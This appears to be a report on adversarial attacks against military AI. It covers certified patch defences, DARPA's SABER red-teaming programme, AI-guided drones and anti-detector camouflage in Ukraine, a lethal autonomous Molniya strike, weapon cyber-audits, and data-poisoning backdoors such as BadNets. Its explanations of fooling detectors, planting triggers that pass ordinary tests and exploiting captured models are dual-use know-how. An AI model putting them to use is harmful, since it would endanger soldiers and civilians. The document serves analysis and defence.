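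ObjectSeeker, from 2023, draws horizontal and vertical lines across an image, blanks out each side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on what is left each time. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, at least one of these partial images does not contain it, and the detector can find the object there. The method is weaker when the patch is in the middle of the object. Blanking out a poster on a car roof also removes much of the car, and the method's guarantee covers only cars that the detector can still recognise from the rest.

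DetectorGuard, from 2021, compares an ordinary detector's boxes with a second estimate of where objects are. If the second estimate shows an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that this reduces performance on normal images by less than 1%. But the system guarantees only that it will either detect a certified object or raise an alert, and an alert does not identify what is there. An opponent could also place adversarial patches just to cause alerts.

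Both methods require the defender to state in advance how many patches there may be and how large, and a bigger patch falls outside the guarantee. Allowing for more or larger patches makes certification harder, because the software has to recognise the object with more of the picture missing. Zheng and colleagues tested both methods against one or two patches within the stated limits and measured an average precision of 68 to 71, while the best defences without a guarantee scored about 84 to 87. They did not test either method with three patches, and the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

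Those scores come from a single attack. The share of people that either method is guaranteed to find under any attack is probably lower. To judge whether such a defence was worth its cost, a buyer would need to know the guaranteed share of vehicles it finds in overhead pictures, for each patch size.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to one fixed model and one defined set of changes. If engineers retrain the detector overnight, as they did for Ukraine, they have to certify the new version from the beginning. With smoothing, they also have to certify each image separately, because p is different for every image.

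A certified answer can also be wrong. If a smoothed classifier calls a tractor a tank in 99% of the noisy copies, the certificate guarantees that small changes will not alter the wrong answer. The same applies when the classifier mislabels a type of vehicle that was not in the training data.

An inflatable tank can deceive a detector without any change to the image. The camera records a real object that looks like a tank, and a certified detector will report a tank. Fog usually changes far more of the picture than any certificate allows, and a jammed receiver gives a navigation system no usable signal. If an intruder replaces the model's files, the proof remains valid only for the old software, which the weapon no longer runs.

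### SABER and whole systems

SABER starts from the idea that an opponent can attack an AI system through its surroundings, sensors, training data or the links between computers, as well as through the model. Its manager at DARPA, the army officer Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model. DARPA's *SABER* page says the risks to AI systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

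DARPA therefore wants a permanent red team, a group with permission to attack its own side's systems. The team would combine physical tricks, adversarial examples, cyber-attacks and electronic warfare. An attack counts only if it makes the AI itself go wrong, so cutting a drone's radio link would not count. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the computer running a model does count, and that language models are outside the programme.

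Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, described two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone with no human control fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, and DARPA scores the red team by

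R = 1 / (a·P + b·T + c·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. This R is unrelated to the limit in randomized smoothing. DARPA requires R to rise by 20% between the first experiment and the third.

The score measures the red team's progress better than it measures the danger to the vehicle, so a commander would learn more from P alone. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5), T and C are also 0.5, and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the team then halves the cost of its attack and changes nothing else, R rises to 2.4 and meets the 20% target, although the vehicle is no slower.

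The main contracts came almost a year after the announcement. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice. BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin on the same day. In May, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

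DARPA had published no results from either exercise by early December 2026. Its plan allows four months for preparation, so if the 24 months began in February, the ground exercise would have started around June and would end around February 2027. The drone exercise would last until about November 2027. Bastian plans to keep part of the work classified, so the public may never learn which attacks succeeded.

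## AI-guided attack drones in Ukraine in 2026

Both armies in Ukraine use AI-guided drones in combat, and each is looking for ways to deceive the other's drones. With most of these drones, a person chooses the target and the software only tracks it. Some Russian drones, and some that Ukraine is testing, appear to choose targets themselves.

### Why jamming led to target lock

Most small attack drones in the war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another carries the video back, and a jammer can disrupt either. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, described standard FPV drones as highly susceptible to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's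 *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports tens of thousands of jammers along the front.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 paper from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Pilots said that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage only 30 to 50%. One reason is that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which reach about 200 to 300 metres. As a drone attacks, it flies towards the jammer and away from its pilot. When it is 200 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's if both transmit at the same power.

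Hills and buildings can also cut the link, and signals can take two or three seconds to get through. A truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

Target lock avoids these problems by handing control to the drone's own computer before the drone reaches the jammer. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, the drone covers the last 300 metres in 12 seconds, and the software needs no radio signal during that time.

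### How the drone follows its target

CSIS describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, which drone makers named as one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies towards the target area, with an enlarged part of the video in a corner of the screen. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot has found a target and locked on to it, the software flies the final approach. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

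The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module that costs about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the chosen truck and two programs start, one to track the truck and the other to fly the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the outline as the truck moves.

The simplest trackers store the part of the image inside the square, then search the same area of the next frame for the closest match and move the square there. They have to keep updating the stored picture, because a truck looks ten times as wide from 50 metres as from 500. Each update can include a little of the road by mistake, and these errors can build up until the square slides off the truck.

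### What breaks the lock

If the truck drives behind trees, the software has nothing to match. It can use the truck's last known speed to predict where the truck will come out, but the driver may have braked or turned. If the software keeps updating its stored picture while the truck is hidden, it may end up following the trees.

An abrupt movement by either the truck or the drone can take the truck outside the area that the software searches. A gust that turns the drone's camera by 5 degrees shifts everything in the image by about 40 pixels, if the camera has a 90-degree view and the image is 720 pixels wide.

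In poor light, a drone's camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, and a dark truck contrasts less with the road. Fog, rain and snow also reduce contrast. CSIS reports that sensor faults in harsh weather and difficulty tracking fast or camouflaged targets have slowed the use of AI in Ukraine.

A similar object nearby is more dangerous, because the software may not detect the error. When two identical trucks in a convoy overlap in the picture, the tracking square can jump from one to the other. That hardly matters to the attacker, but on a road that soldiers share with civilians, the square could jump to a civilian truck.

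A longer approach gives all these problems more time to occur. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the software keeps hold of the target from one frame to the next 99.9% of the time, at 30 frames a second. A drone that locks on at 300 metres has to hold the target for 360 frames, which it manages 70% of the time. From one kilometre it needs 1,200 frames, and the chance falls to 30%, although a good tracker can sometimes recover a target it has lost. Locking on early helps against jamming but depends more on the software, which also starts with a much smaller image of the target.

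### Hit rates and makers' claims

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, which includes target lock, raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. This is probably the best public estimate, but it comes from interviews with soldiers and with companies that sell the systems, not from a controlled trial. It is also unclear whether the higher figure counts all drones launched or only those that locked on to a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on, and 30 hit, the success rate is 30% of the drones launched but 75% of those that locked on.

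The paper's summary, which describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, doesn't quite fit its percentages. A rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The summary also reports that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, which agrees better with the percentages, though both figures may come from the same interviews.

The manufacturer ZIR System says its module locks on from a kilometre away, hits targets moving at up to 64 km/h and is accurate to about 90 centimetres. VGI-9's maker claims a top target speed of 80 km/h. CSIS is more cautious about accuracy, writing that current systems will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point.

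No army or manufacturer appears to have published a controlled trial from 2025 or 2026, or a count of failed attacks. A useful trial would be cheap. If the true hit rates are 15% without target lock and 75% with it, 20 launches of each kind would produce about 3 hits and 15 hits, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. War on the Rocks puts the price of a mass-produced FPV drone at $400 without explosives or special sensors, so 40 drones would cost about $16,000 before those additions. Armies have probably run such tests and kept the results secret.

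Until recently, few drones had these systems. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. In 2025, Ukraine said that the drones that hit Russian aircraft had used AI to find their targets after losing their signal. The Institute for the Study of War nonetheless judged at the time, in *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

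### The Hornet and the striped trucks

By the summer of 2026, an AI-assisted drone called the Hornet was causing serious trouble on Russian supply roads. The American-made polystyrene drone comes from Swift Beat, former Google head Eric Schmidt's company, and reportedly costs $6,000. RFE/RL reports that Ukraine has used it since the spring as part of a campaign against trucks and other supply equipment up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The software may mark possible targets, the operator selects one, and the drone dives on it by itself. One operator could therefore supervise several drones.

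Some experts suspect that the Hornet can also find and attack targets without an operator. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, said that strikes are "always authorized by a human". Both could be true, since the experts are describing what the drone can do and the spokesperson is describing how Ukraine uses it. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers have said that another Swift Beat drone, the Bumblebee, can work with or without a pilot.

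In late May, pro-Russian bloggers began reporting trucks with bold stripes, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of fairly straight stripes and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both cover even the wheels and tyres. The patterns resemble the dazzle paint that the British navy adopted in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

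Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes would affect a detector if its training pictures did not include them. A detector probably learns to recognize Russian trucks partly by their dark green paint and the letter Z. De Cubber added that developers deliberately keep military detectors narrow, so that a model trained on military buses does not also mark school buses. A narrow detector raises fewer false alarms but is easier to defeat by repainting the vehicle.

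Todd Humphreys, who led the GPS spoofing test in New Mexico, also thinks the paint may work better than many people expect, because it makes trucks look different from those in the software's training data. But he expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again.

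Retraining a detector can take thousands of pictures, but Ukraine can then copy the new model to every drone, while the Russians have to repaint every truck. Retraining can also be fast. CSIS reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. Developers may not need photographs of each new paint pattern. They could add random stripes to their existing pictures of trucks, much as the ARMOR team put random colours on cars, so that the detector learns to rely less on paint. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of new patterns.

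The stripes also differ from the optimised patches researchers have tested, because nobody appears to have designed them against a particular detector. Random patterns also lowered a detector's scores in the Adelaide simulations, so the stripes may still have some effect. How much they would affect the Hornet's software is unknown.

### Human operators and thermal cameras

Like a printed patch, the paint can help only while software is searching for targets, because a person watching the video will probably notice a striped truck sooner than a green one. Once the operator has locked on, the stripes may even help the drone track the truck, because sharp edges are easy to follow from frame to frame. Newdick adds that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This training might also protect civilian drivers, because a striped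 truck is almost certainly military.

Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the zebra stripes painted on Russian vehicles would not stop his crews in any way. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) gives no figures to support this, and a commander has good reason to sound confident. A Russian military channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) also thought the stripes unlikely to affect current software, but added that only practice would tell.

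Another objection is that paint does not affect thermal cameras. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express argues this in SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks*, adding that an operator using a thermal camera may not notice the stripes. This is mostly right, but on a sunny day the stripes could show up faintly in a thermal image, as the printed patterns of Long and colleagues did. A comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) leaves the question open, because the result depends on the quality of the sensors and software, how a drone combines its cameras, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

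Nobody has published a measurement of the paint's effect in the field. Videos of burning striped trucks can't show it, because they leave out the trucks that drones flew past without detecting. A fair comparison would count how often the software marks striped and plain trucks on the same roads, and only Ukraine has that data.

### Tyres on aircraft and decoy vehicles

Russia had tried something similar on its aircraft. In August 2023, satellite pictures showed old tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base. TWZ, the website that Newdick writes for, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that recognise their targets by matching images. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this explanation in 2024, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on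 its wings. Moore gave no failure rates, and her remark does not show that any Ukrainian weapon missed because of the tyres. Tyres would also do little against a weapon that flies to the coordinates of a parked aircraft.

Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles to empty concrete. A painted outline has no height and probably little heat contrast, so a second sensor should expose it. By July 2026, some Russian drones had dazzle paint too, according to an Economist article that Infobae republished. The paint is presumably meant to confuse Ukrainian interceptor drones.

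Inflatable vehicles are more convincing but expensive. *War on the Rocks* gives a range of $10,000 to $100,000 for a high-quality model. That is worth spending to draw a Javelin missile, which cost the Pentagon about $217,000 in 2021. Against $400 drones, a $10,000 decoy would have to attract 25 to match its cost. It would need to attract only two $6,000 Hornets, so decoys may make more sense along supply roads than at the front. These sums leave out the main benefit, which is saving a real truck from attack.

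Russia already uses decoys this way in the air. It sends unarmed foam and plywood drones, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, alongside its armed ones. Each costs less than $10,000 and carries a lens that strengthens its radar echo, making it look like an armed drone. According to media reports, decoys have made up half the drones in some attacks. Ukraine has to decide whether to fire at each one, and a Western interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars or more.

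It is much less clear how well ground decoys fool automated recognition. A *War on the Rocks* article by the head of a company that makes decoys describes this effect as a proposal, not an observed result. An employee of The Fourth Law told WhoWhatWhy that its system can tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart, but gave no error rates. CSIS lists decoys among the things that confuse recognition software, but also reports that AI can identify them. Target lock does not help, because it will follow an inflatable tank as steadily as a real one.

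### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The Molniya is one of Russia's cheapest attack drones. It has a plywood body and foam wings, and its materials cost less than $500, according to UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* (2026). The standard version has a range of up to 40 kilometres and needs a radio link to its pilot. In Ukrinform's *Fedorov rules out mass installation of anti-drone nets in Zaporizhzhia*, the head of the regional administration said that Ukrainian forces were jamming many of them. This jamming gave Russia a strong reason to build a version without a link, and Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

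On 6 July, a Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city, hit a nearby wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports the conclusions of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. They believe that people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that its software then picked the exact target, "most likely propane tanks".

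Investigators found no control antennas on the drones that hit the city. According to Meduza, the one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. That almost rules out a pilot with a radio link. But the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out that missing antennas do not prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly a preset route.

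The drones also carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed this from photographs of modules in two other drones, which had not exploded. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, described the module as "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module is much weaker evidence about what happened on 6 July, because a drone could use it only to navigate. A year earlier, a Shahed drone in Ukraine had both the same type of module and a radio control link, according to *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025).

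The most important evidence is the unencrypted data stored on the module. Ukrainian officials said they could view terrain pictures that helped the drone stay on course, and code showing which types of object it had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

The table compares these findings with three explanations of how the drone worked.

| Finding | Pilot with a radio link | Preset route only | Software that chose the target |
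|---|---|---|---|
| No antennas or radio signals | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Nvidia module | Fits | Fits, if used to navigate | Fits |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Code for recognising and attacking targets | Fits | Hard to explain | Fits |

The case therefore depends on two findings. The missing antennas make a remote pilot very unlikely, and the code makes a simple preset route unlikely. Together they are good evidence that Russia built the drone to choose its own target. However, the account of the code comes from officials on one side of the war, and Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

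It is less certain that the drone had already selected the tanks as targets when it crashed. It might have detected them and failed to get round the building in between, or it might have been following its programmed route when it hit the wall. A recording of the drone's last few seconds of video and steering commands could show which happened, but none is public.

Russia may also have been testing more than one design. In early July, Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* described a captured Molniya that had a camera, no antenna and a different computer, the FlyCore FC-202.

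Bondar described the strike as the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Autonomous drones may have killed people earlier in the war. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test two years earlier, in which ten drones with no human control flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers.

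### Sheets around the propane tanks

People in Zaporizhzhia have started to disguise likely targets. They set up plastic sheets at unusual angles around propane tanks to make the tanks harder for software to recognise, according to a *Rzeczpospolita* article based mainly on the Times investigation. *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* (2026), a Slovenian news report, also describes slanted sheets over the tanks, but it relies on an Austrian newspaper's summary of the Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

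The sheets could work for the same reason as the stripes, and unlike the stripes they hide a tank's shape as well as its colour. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, said that the Russian software had been trained on particular objects in virtual reality. If the simulated tanks had no sheets around them, the software may not recognise real tanks that do. But nobody has published a test, and the sheets would not stop the drone from reaching the petrol station. It is unclear what the software does there if it finds no tank. It might pick a petrol pump or dive at the programmed position.

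### What removing the radio link costs

A drone with no radio link has no signal for jammers to block or radio detectors to pick up, so Ukraine has to shoot it down. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that small Ukrainian interceptor drones made the first confirmed interception of an autonomous Molniya. The Molniya is still a slow target, but interceptors cost more than jamming, and the lack of radio signals may leave less time to launch them.

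Removing the link also removes the person who could correct a mistake. With target lock, a pilot has at least looked at the target before the software takes over. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, said that a human pilot, unlike an algorithm, can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment. A pilot watching the video on 6 July might have noticed the wall or a young woman running.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose Russia launches 100 remotely piloted drones. Jamming stops 70, and of the other 30, 29 attack correct targets and one attacks a wrong target. Now suppose Russia launches 100 autonomous drones, jamming stops none, and the software chooses the wrong target 10% of the time, so 90 attack correct targets and ten attack wrong ones. Correct attacks have risen about threefold and wrong ones tenfold, but a commander who counts only successful strikes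 would miss the rise in wrong ones.

A human pilot does not guarantee restraint. UNIAN reports that Molniyas hit the village of Odnorobivka six times on 15 June, damaging house after house on one street. If pilots were flying those drones, as they usually do with Molniyas, human control did not protect the residents. Better software might not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia either, because people chose to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and an accurate hit on a propane tank might have killed more people.

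Kramer also reports the opposite argument, that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons because an artillery shell falls without any check on what is below. An autonomous drone could in principle abort its attack if its camera showed civilians near the target. But its designers would have to include that check, and the software would have to recognise people reliably in smoke, poor light and unfamiliar streets. Ukraine has tested its own target-choosing drones against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said no civilians had died in the tests.

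Drones can also resist jamming while a person still controls them. Some FPV drones trail a thin glass fibre that carries the video and commands, so they need no radio signal. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says Russia is already testing a Molniya with a fibre. The newest Molniya still uses radio but sends its video digitally, which Ukraine's equipment for intercepting analogue video cannot pick up.

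## Cyber-attack on weapons and on the models inside them

A drone with no radio link is harder to hack in flight because an intruder has no signal to enter through. But an opponent can still interfere when people write its software, train its model or load both onto the drone. The most detailed public evidence on how well weapons resist hacking is a 2018 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for the US Congress.

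### What the test teams found

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed reports of tests between 2012 and 2017 in which military teams tried to break into weapons under development. Nearly every major programme tested had weaknesses serious enough to stop the weapon from doing its job. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Other testers took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and manipulated the system.

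Most of the methods were basic. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. One system sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password. In some cases, scanning alone shut down parts of a system, and one team had to stop a test for safety reasons.

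Slow repairs and poor detection matter more than the password guessed in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that the speed of a break-in is a poor measure of security, because a determined opponent could spend months or years on one. One weapon programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Another team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. In another test, the alarm software correctly detected the attack, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed.

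None of these weaknesses depends on AI, but a learned detector could make intrusions even harder to notice. A crew used to missed trucks in snow would have little reason to suspect that an intruder had raised the detector's confidence threshold.

### Why programme offices discounted the results

GAO also interviewed officials from nine weapon programme offices. Many said their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test, and they pointed to the security measures they had installed. Others objected that the testers had received more information and access than a real opponent would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra access makes up for the testers' limits on time and money, which real opponents do not face.

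The objection is partly right, since an attack that takes an hour with inside help may take longer for an outsider starting from nothing. But the objection matters little when the attacker is a government that may have spent years stealing designs, and any attacker can look up a default password without inside help.

The audit has other limits. GAO picked the nine offices to cover every service and warned that they do not represent all programmes. The choice of offices mainly affects the findings about officials' attitudes, because the finding that nearly all the weapons had serious weaknesses comes from the test reports. GAO kept the weapons' names secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether missiles did better than ships. The makers may have fixed some weaknesses before the weapons entered service.

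But the tests probably missed many vulnerabilities. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers mostly imitated unskilled or moderately skilled attackers, did not look for counterfeit parts, and in one case could not attack a contractor's network that the weapon used. The audit is strong evidence that weapons of that period were easy to break into, but it does not show how likely an opponent would be to disable a particular weapon in war.

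### Test results in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures are slightly better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's test office, judged six of 12 systems able to survive the threats they would face. The other six fell short wholly or partly, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) passed. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass by chance about one time in eight, so the improvement may not be real. The systems also differ from year to year, and the judgement covers physical attack as well as hacking.

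Some weapons enter service before anyone has properly tested their resistance to cyber-attack. The Small Diameter Bomb II is a 250-pound American glide bomb that can hit moving vehicles. Aircraft can send it new target positions in flight over an encrypted radio link, which makes cyber security especially important. When the Air Force declared the bomb ready for initial use in September 2022, DOT&E reported that its resistance to cyber-attack was unknown because the manufacturer had not supplied adequate test equipment. The Air Force's 2019 tests had used a bomb that did not match the production version. In March 2026, DOT&E wrote that nobody had yet addressed these gaps.

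Fewer people are now available to find such gaps. GAO concluded in June 2026 that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how widely and deeply DOT&E could oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

### The ways in

An intruder can reach a weapon through the suppliers that write its code and make its parts, often on networks the military does not control. GAO gives a civilian example, the 2013 theft of data on 41 million customers of the American retailer Target. The attackers got in through a refrigeration and heating contractor, then reached the payment system because it shared a network with less sensitive equipment.

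Attackers can also get in through software updates. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had added code to a network-management program made by SolarWinds, an American company, before the company released it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered update, which looked genuine because SolarWinds itself had sent it out. Installing updates slowly is also dangerous, because it leaves the weapon with a weakness that the opponent may already know about. Officials in one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months.

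Maintenance equipment can carry malicious software even to weapons that never connect to the internet. A technician may plug the same laptop into dozens of aircraft or missiles, so one infected laptop could cause failures across a whole unit. An opponent has to repeat a decoy or smokescreen at every target, but a malicious update reaches every weapon that would have received the genuine one.

Attackers may be able to get in through radio links and even radar receivers, because these accept signals from outside. In assessments during the 2023 fiscal year, DOT&E found that fairly simple cyber-attacks by radio critically disrupted missions. An intruder can instead attack the command software that sends the weapon its targets. If someone changes a coordinate there, a satellite-guided bomb will hit the wrong building even if its navigation works perfectly.

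### Attacks in real wars

The clearest wartime case is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces, among others. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers entered the network's management system and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack cut communications but did not change how any weapon worked, and its effect on Ukraine's defence is disputed.

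In 2009, American officials confirmed that Iraqi militants had used cheap commercial software to record live video from Predator drones. The militants could watch the video because the link was unencrypted, but they could not control the drones.

A third case is much less certain. In 2016, the security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had infected a phone app that Ukrainian gunners used to aim howitzers. CrowdStrike first linked the app to the loss of more than 80% of one type of howitzer. After the institute whose data it had used objected, it cut the figure to 15–20%. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that the app had caused such losses.

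There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone hacking a weapon's recognition model in war. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, imagine a cyber-attack that subtly changes the settings of a drone swarm's targeting model, so that the drones attack civilian buildings. GAO's findings make the intrusion plausible, but the rest of the scenario is conjecture.

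### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Attackers can also sabotage a learned model by adding false or mislabelled images to its training data, which is called data poisoning. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which an ordinary test will probably reveal. Poisoning can also plant a hidden trigger, which is harder to find because the model works normally until a particular mark appears in the scene.

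Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error. If a share q of the pictures contains the mark and a false label, the total to reduce is

(1 − q) × error on ordinary pictures + q × error on marked pictures

where an "error" on a marked picture means failing to give the false label. Ordinary pictures do not contain the mark, so the model can do well on both parts at once. It learns to recognise vehicles correctly and also learns the exception. A test on ordinary pictures measures only the first part, so it can give an excellent score however well the trigger works.

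Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a detector for American road signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The detector was almost as accurate as a normal one on unmarked signs, but it misclassified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake with a real stop sign after they stuck a yellow note on it. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the square still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25%. Retraining a detector overnight for new terrain, as American staff did for Ukraine, might therefore weaken a trigger without removing it.

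The experiment favoured the attackers, because they controlled the training data and a road sign fills far more of a picture than a truck seen from a drone. A sticky note on a truck would be invisible from most altitudes. But a trigger can look more ordinary than an adversarial patch, because the attacker chooses the mark in advance and trains the model to respond to it, rather than having to find a pattern that fools a finished model.

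Checking the pictures by hand helps only if the poisoner has altered many of them. Suppose an inspector examines 200 pictures at random from a training set of 10,000. If 100 of the 10,000 are poisoned, the chance of seeing at least one is about 87%. If only ten are poisoned, the chance falls to 18%. The inspector also has to recognise that something is wrong with the picture. Whether ten poisoned pictures can create a reliable trigger depends on the model and the mark.

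An opponent may not need to hack anything, because many of the training pictures show its own vehicles. If Ukraine trained its drones to look for striped trucks, for example, Russia could paint stripes on scrapped trucks and leave them beside the road. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

### Copying a model from a captured weapon

Every weapon that runs a model carries a copy of it, and some weapons crash without exploding, so an enemy can sometimes recover the copy. Ukrainian officials say they could read the code stored on a Russian Molniya drone, which suggests that makers do not always encrypt the files on their weapons.

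The files are also small. YOLOv5m, the detector in the fog experiments, consists of about 21 million numbers, which take up about 42 megabytes at two bytes each. One test team in GAO's audit downloaded 100 gigabytes from a weapon system, enough for more than 2,000 such models.

An opponent with a copy of a detection model can test ways to fool it before trying them in the field. If Russian units had the detector from a Ukrainian drone, they could photograph a truck in 50 paint schemes and see how each one scored the same day, without risking any trucks. They would still have to guess how the drone's operator would react.

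How much protection secrecy gives depends on the model. Keeping the model secret preserved little accuracy in RAND's experiment with small pictures, and in the ARMOR tests a roof patch made for the defended detector worked only somewhat better than one made for the undefended version. Designers should therefore assume that the model will leak and make it hard to fool even for someone who has a copy. Replacing the model after a capture gives limited protection, because a pattern that fools the old version may also fool the new one.

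### The US Army's command network

The US Army's new command network shows how some of the problems GAO found earlier can reappear in new software. The network, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), combines data from soldiers, vehicles and sensors into one picture of the battlefield. Its developers include Anduril, which makes drones and military software, and Palantir, which built most of the Maven platform.

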